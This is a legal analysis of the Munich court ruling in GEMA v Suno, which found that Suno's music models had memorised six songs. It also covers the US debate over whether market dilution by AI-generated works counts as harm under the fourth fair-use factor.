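GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters, won the first court ruling on Suno's training. It had sued in January 2025 over "Atemlos durch die Nacht", "Daddy Cool", "Rasputin", "Big in Japan", "Forever Young" and the chorus of "Mambo No. 5". The case concerned the musical compositions, not the lyrics or recordings.

GEMA's staff and lawyers tested versions 3.5 and 4 of Suno by typing in a song's original lyrics, its title and a musical style. They gave no instructions about melody, harmony or rhythm, and submitted the same prompt repeatedly. Suno makes two recordings for each prompt, so the last column is twice the number of prompts.

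| Song | Style they typed | Identical prompts | Recordings produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Atemlos durch die Nacht" | Schlager (German pop) | 176 | 352 |
| "Big in Japan" | 80s, synth pop, male voices | 124 | 248 |
| "Daddy Cool" | 70s, disco, electronic, soul, funk | 14 | 28 |
| "Forever Young" | 80s, synth pop, male voices | 12 | 24 |
| "Rasputin" | Disco, late 70s | 8 | 16 |
| "Mambo No. 5" (chorus) | Latino pop | 4 | 8 |

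GEMA then gave the court the recordings that most closely resembled the originals. Suno argued that the user was responsible for the results, because GEMA had written complex prompts designed to produce infringing songs. The court rejected this argument on 31 July 2026, finding that the prompts were simple and open-ended and that Suno's models had determined the music.

They concluded that the models had memorised the songs. A model memorises a work when its parameters, the numbers it adjusts during training, hold enough information for it to reproduce the work or a recognisable part of it. Before training, Suno had paired each song's audio with text such as its title, genre and lyrics, which helps explain how GEMA's prompts could get the model to reproduce the melody.

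The "Atemlos" recording was the best match among 352, which makes it weaker evidence of how often this happens, but it's still good evidence of memorisation. The lyrics would guide the rhythm of the singing to some extent, but a model that had never stored the tune would be very unlikely to write the same melody in 352 attempts. The test doesn't show how often users who write their own lyrics get somebody else's tune.

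Suno had stored the models on servers in Germany, so the court treated the memorised songs as unauthorised copies there. German law allows some copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. The court held that this exception covers extracting information from works, but not keeping reproducible copies in a model, and Suno hadn't obtained the songs lawfully anyway. It also held Suno directly responsible for communicating the songs to the public, according to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026). The court rejected one alternative argument from GEMA, that Suno had infringed the separate right of making works available on demand, because a work that may take 176 prompts to retrieve isn't available at a time of the user's choosing.

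The court ordered Suno to stop using the six songs in these ways. Suno faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. It must also pay damages, in an amount still to be decided, and tell GEMA how much it used the songs and how much it earned from them. The damages and disclosure orders cover only four of the songs. They exclude "Big in Japan" and "Forever Young" because one of the three writers of those songs had not signed GEMA's supplementary agreement for the case. Once the ruling becomes final, GEMA may publish it in the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung at Suno's expense.

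Simmons & Simmons wrote in mid-August that the judgment wasn't yet final and that Suno could still appeal. Neither side appears to have announced an appeal since. Other courts may see memorisation differently. In Getty Images' case against the image generator Stability AI, the English High Court found no memorisation in the model. The Court of Appeal was due to hear that case in November.

### The German court's view of US law

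German procedure let GEMA bring all its claims against Suno in one court. The Munich judges had to apply US law to the claims about training, because Suno trained its models in the United States and European rules on cross-border disputes required them to use the law of the country where the copying happened. They studied US statutes and cases themselves, partly in the library of a Max Planck institute in Munich, and declined to appoint an expert on US law.

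They decided all four fair-use factors against Suno. They accepted that training a model to create new music could in general be transformative, but found that Suno hadn't transformed these songs because its outputs were so similar to them. They also treated bypassing the rolling cipher as bad faith. On the fourth factor, they found that the outputs could replace the originals, and cited YouTube tutorials on making covers of well-known songs with Suno, according to SKW Schwarz.

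GEMA presented the judgment as confirmation that AI companies need a licence to use its members' music, but its *Court rules in favour of music creators* leaves out how much the judges relied on the similar outputs. The judges distinguished Suno's case from *Bartz* and *Kadrey* because the authors in those cases had not shown that the models reproduced substantial parts of their books. A company whose generator learned from the same songs but never reproduced them might have won in Munich on this point.

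This makes the judgment less useful to Universal and Sony. They are suing over recordings, and US copyright in a recording doesn't cover imitations. GEMA sued over compositions, which a new recording can infringe by using the same melody. The labels could still argue that close imitations replace their recordings in the market. The judgment may persuade Saylor on that point, but he doesn't have to follow a German court's reading of US law.

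The Munich judges also didn't need the theory of dilution, because they were comparing particular songs with recognisable versions of them. Most Suno songs don't copy any one composition, so the signatories' complaint about royalties depends on a broader theory of harm.

### Does dilution count as harm?

Market dilution is the theory that a large number of competing AI works can count as harm under the fourth factor even if none of them copies an existing work. Chhabria explained it most fully in *Kadrey*. He started from the purpose of copyright, which is to give people a reason to create, and reasoned that copying usually isn't fair use if it seriously reduces what creators can earn. A generative model can produce huge numbers of competing works with very little human effort because it learned from the works it may displace. He therefore thought judges should count the lost sales even where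 the new works aren't similar enough to infringe.

He expected the harm to vary with the type of work. Readers who want a particular author's memoir won't easily accept a substitute, but readers of romance or spy novels might. This reasoning suggests that background music is more vulnerable than a famous singer's new album.

Meta still won because the authors had offered no useful evidence of dilution. Chhabria wrote that if they had offered any evidence a jury could have accepted, the fourth factor "would have needed to go to a jury" (quoted by Winters and Mechling). His discussion of dilution wasn't necessary to the result, so it isn't binding.

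Alsup had rejected the same theory days earlier in *Bartz*. He compared training a model to teaching schoolchildren to write well, which could also lead to an explosion of competing books. He wrote that this was "not the kind of competitive or creative displacement that concerns the Copyright Act", because the law doesn't protect authors from competition. Chhabria found the comparison unconvincing because a class of children can't produce countless books with almost no effort.

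The two judges disagree about which harms are relevant as well as how large they are. Alsup would not count competition from works that don't copy protected expression, so even proof of large losses might not help the labels. Chhabria would count it, and the size of the losses could decide the case. Neither ruling binds Saylor, who sits in a different federal circuit.

The US Copyright Office supported the dilution theory in the third part of its AI report, released in a pre-publication version in May 2025. It acknowledged entering "uncharted territory", but reasoned that the fourth factor covers any effect on the potential market, and gave diluted royalty pools as an example. National Law Review's *Universal Music Group May Have Admitted "Dilution" Theory in Copyright Infringement Case* (2026) quotes the "uncharted territory" phrase but omits the Office's conclusion. Chamber of Progress,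 a technology industry group that counts Suno among its partners, wrote the article. The Office's view is only advisory, and judges are free to reject it.

Edward Lee, a law professor at Santa Clara University, objects that under the dilution theory, every output of a generator could harm every work in its training data. Infringement normally requires a new work to be substantially similar to protected parts of an old one. Lee says the theory would in effect let authors own whole genres, which the Constitution's copyright clause doesn't allow. He also argues that restricting non-infringing works because of speculative harm would violate the First Amendment.

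Lee is right that the theory counts harm from works that are themselves legal. But it wouldn't make those works infringing or extend the labels' rights from their 560 recordings to country music as a genre. It also wouldn't give them a claim against a company that flooded Spotify without copying anyone's recordings, because a court would consider that harm only when deciding whether to excuse copying that had already taken place.

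Causation is a bigger difficulty for the labels. If v6 had been trained only on licensed music and its users' songs still diluted royalties as much as those from earlier models, Suno could argue that the harm came from cheap music generation in general, not from the unlicensed copying. The labels would need to show that their recordings made Suno's songs better or more popular. This seems likely for the older models, because the labels own so much of the world's popular music, but somebody would have to measure it.

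The labels also have an advantage over the authors in *Kadrey*. Under pro rata payment, the labels can lose money even if no listener switches from a human song to an AI one, whereas an author would have to show that readers bought fewer books. Suno could reply that the services' payment rules cause this loss, and that the services can change those rules, as YouTube and Tidal have done.

In a narrower case, the Third Circuit appeals court held on 29 September 2026 that ROSS Intelligence had not made fair use of Westlaw's legal case summaries when it trained a rival search tool on them. The ruling helps the labels somewhat, because ROSS also used copied material to build a competing product. But the judges distinguished its search tool from generative AI, so they didn't resolve the dispute between Alsup and Chhabria. The Third Circuit's decisions also don't bind courts in Massachusetts.

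### Universal's assurances to investors

The labels weakened their own argument about dilution in March 2026, when Universal's Michael Nash told investors that the company saw "no indication that AI royalty dilution is a material issue" for its revenue. A few days later he told a London conference that people had "massively over-extrapolated" the risk from a few anecdotes.

On 12 March Suno's lawyer read Nash's comments to investors into the court record. Universal's lawyers said the remarks were irrelevant and asked Magistrate Judge Paul Levenson to stop Suno from seeking evidence about them and the data behind them. Levenson refused, according to National Law Review. His decision lets Suno investigate what Universal knew about AI listening. It doesn't settle whether dilution counts as harm or whether Nash's remarks disprove it.

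The remarks are good evidence that Universal's present loss is small, and they fit the streaming services' figures. But the fourth factor also covers harm to the potential market. The Supreme Court has said judges should consider what would happen if conduct like the defendant's became widespread and unrestricted. The labels can therefore concede that AI tracks cost them little in 2026 and still argue that their losses would be much larger if any company could train on any recording for free.

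Nash made that argument harder to sustain by saying that "we don't have to theorize about the future of AI saturation", because 60,000 AI tracks were already arriving each day and few people were playing them. Suno can cite this against a forecast of growing harm. The labels' best reply is that the quality of AI music and listeners' habits can change, and that services might not keep the filters and payment rules that now limit dilution. Sony can add that Nash wasn't speaking for it.

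Universal says its contracts keep AI tracks out of the calculation of its royalties. If so, AI music may harm its recordings less than it harms those of musicians without such protection. The independent musicians suing Suno could then have stronger evidence of dilution than Universal does, although they have far less money for experts and lawyers.

In their new complaint, the labels cite Deezer's finding that AI tracks made up more than half of daily uploads in July 2026. The figure is weak evidence of dilution because it counts uploads instead of streams. A forecast comparing AI tracks' share of counted streams with and without unlicensed training would be much more useful. The first expert reports in the original case are due on 28 January 2027.
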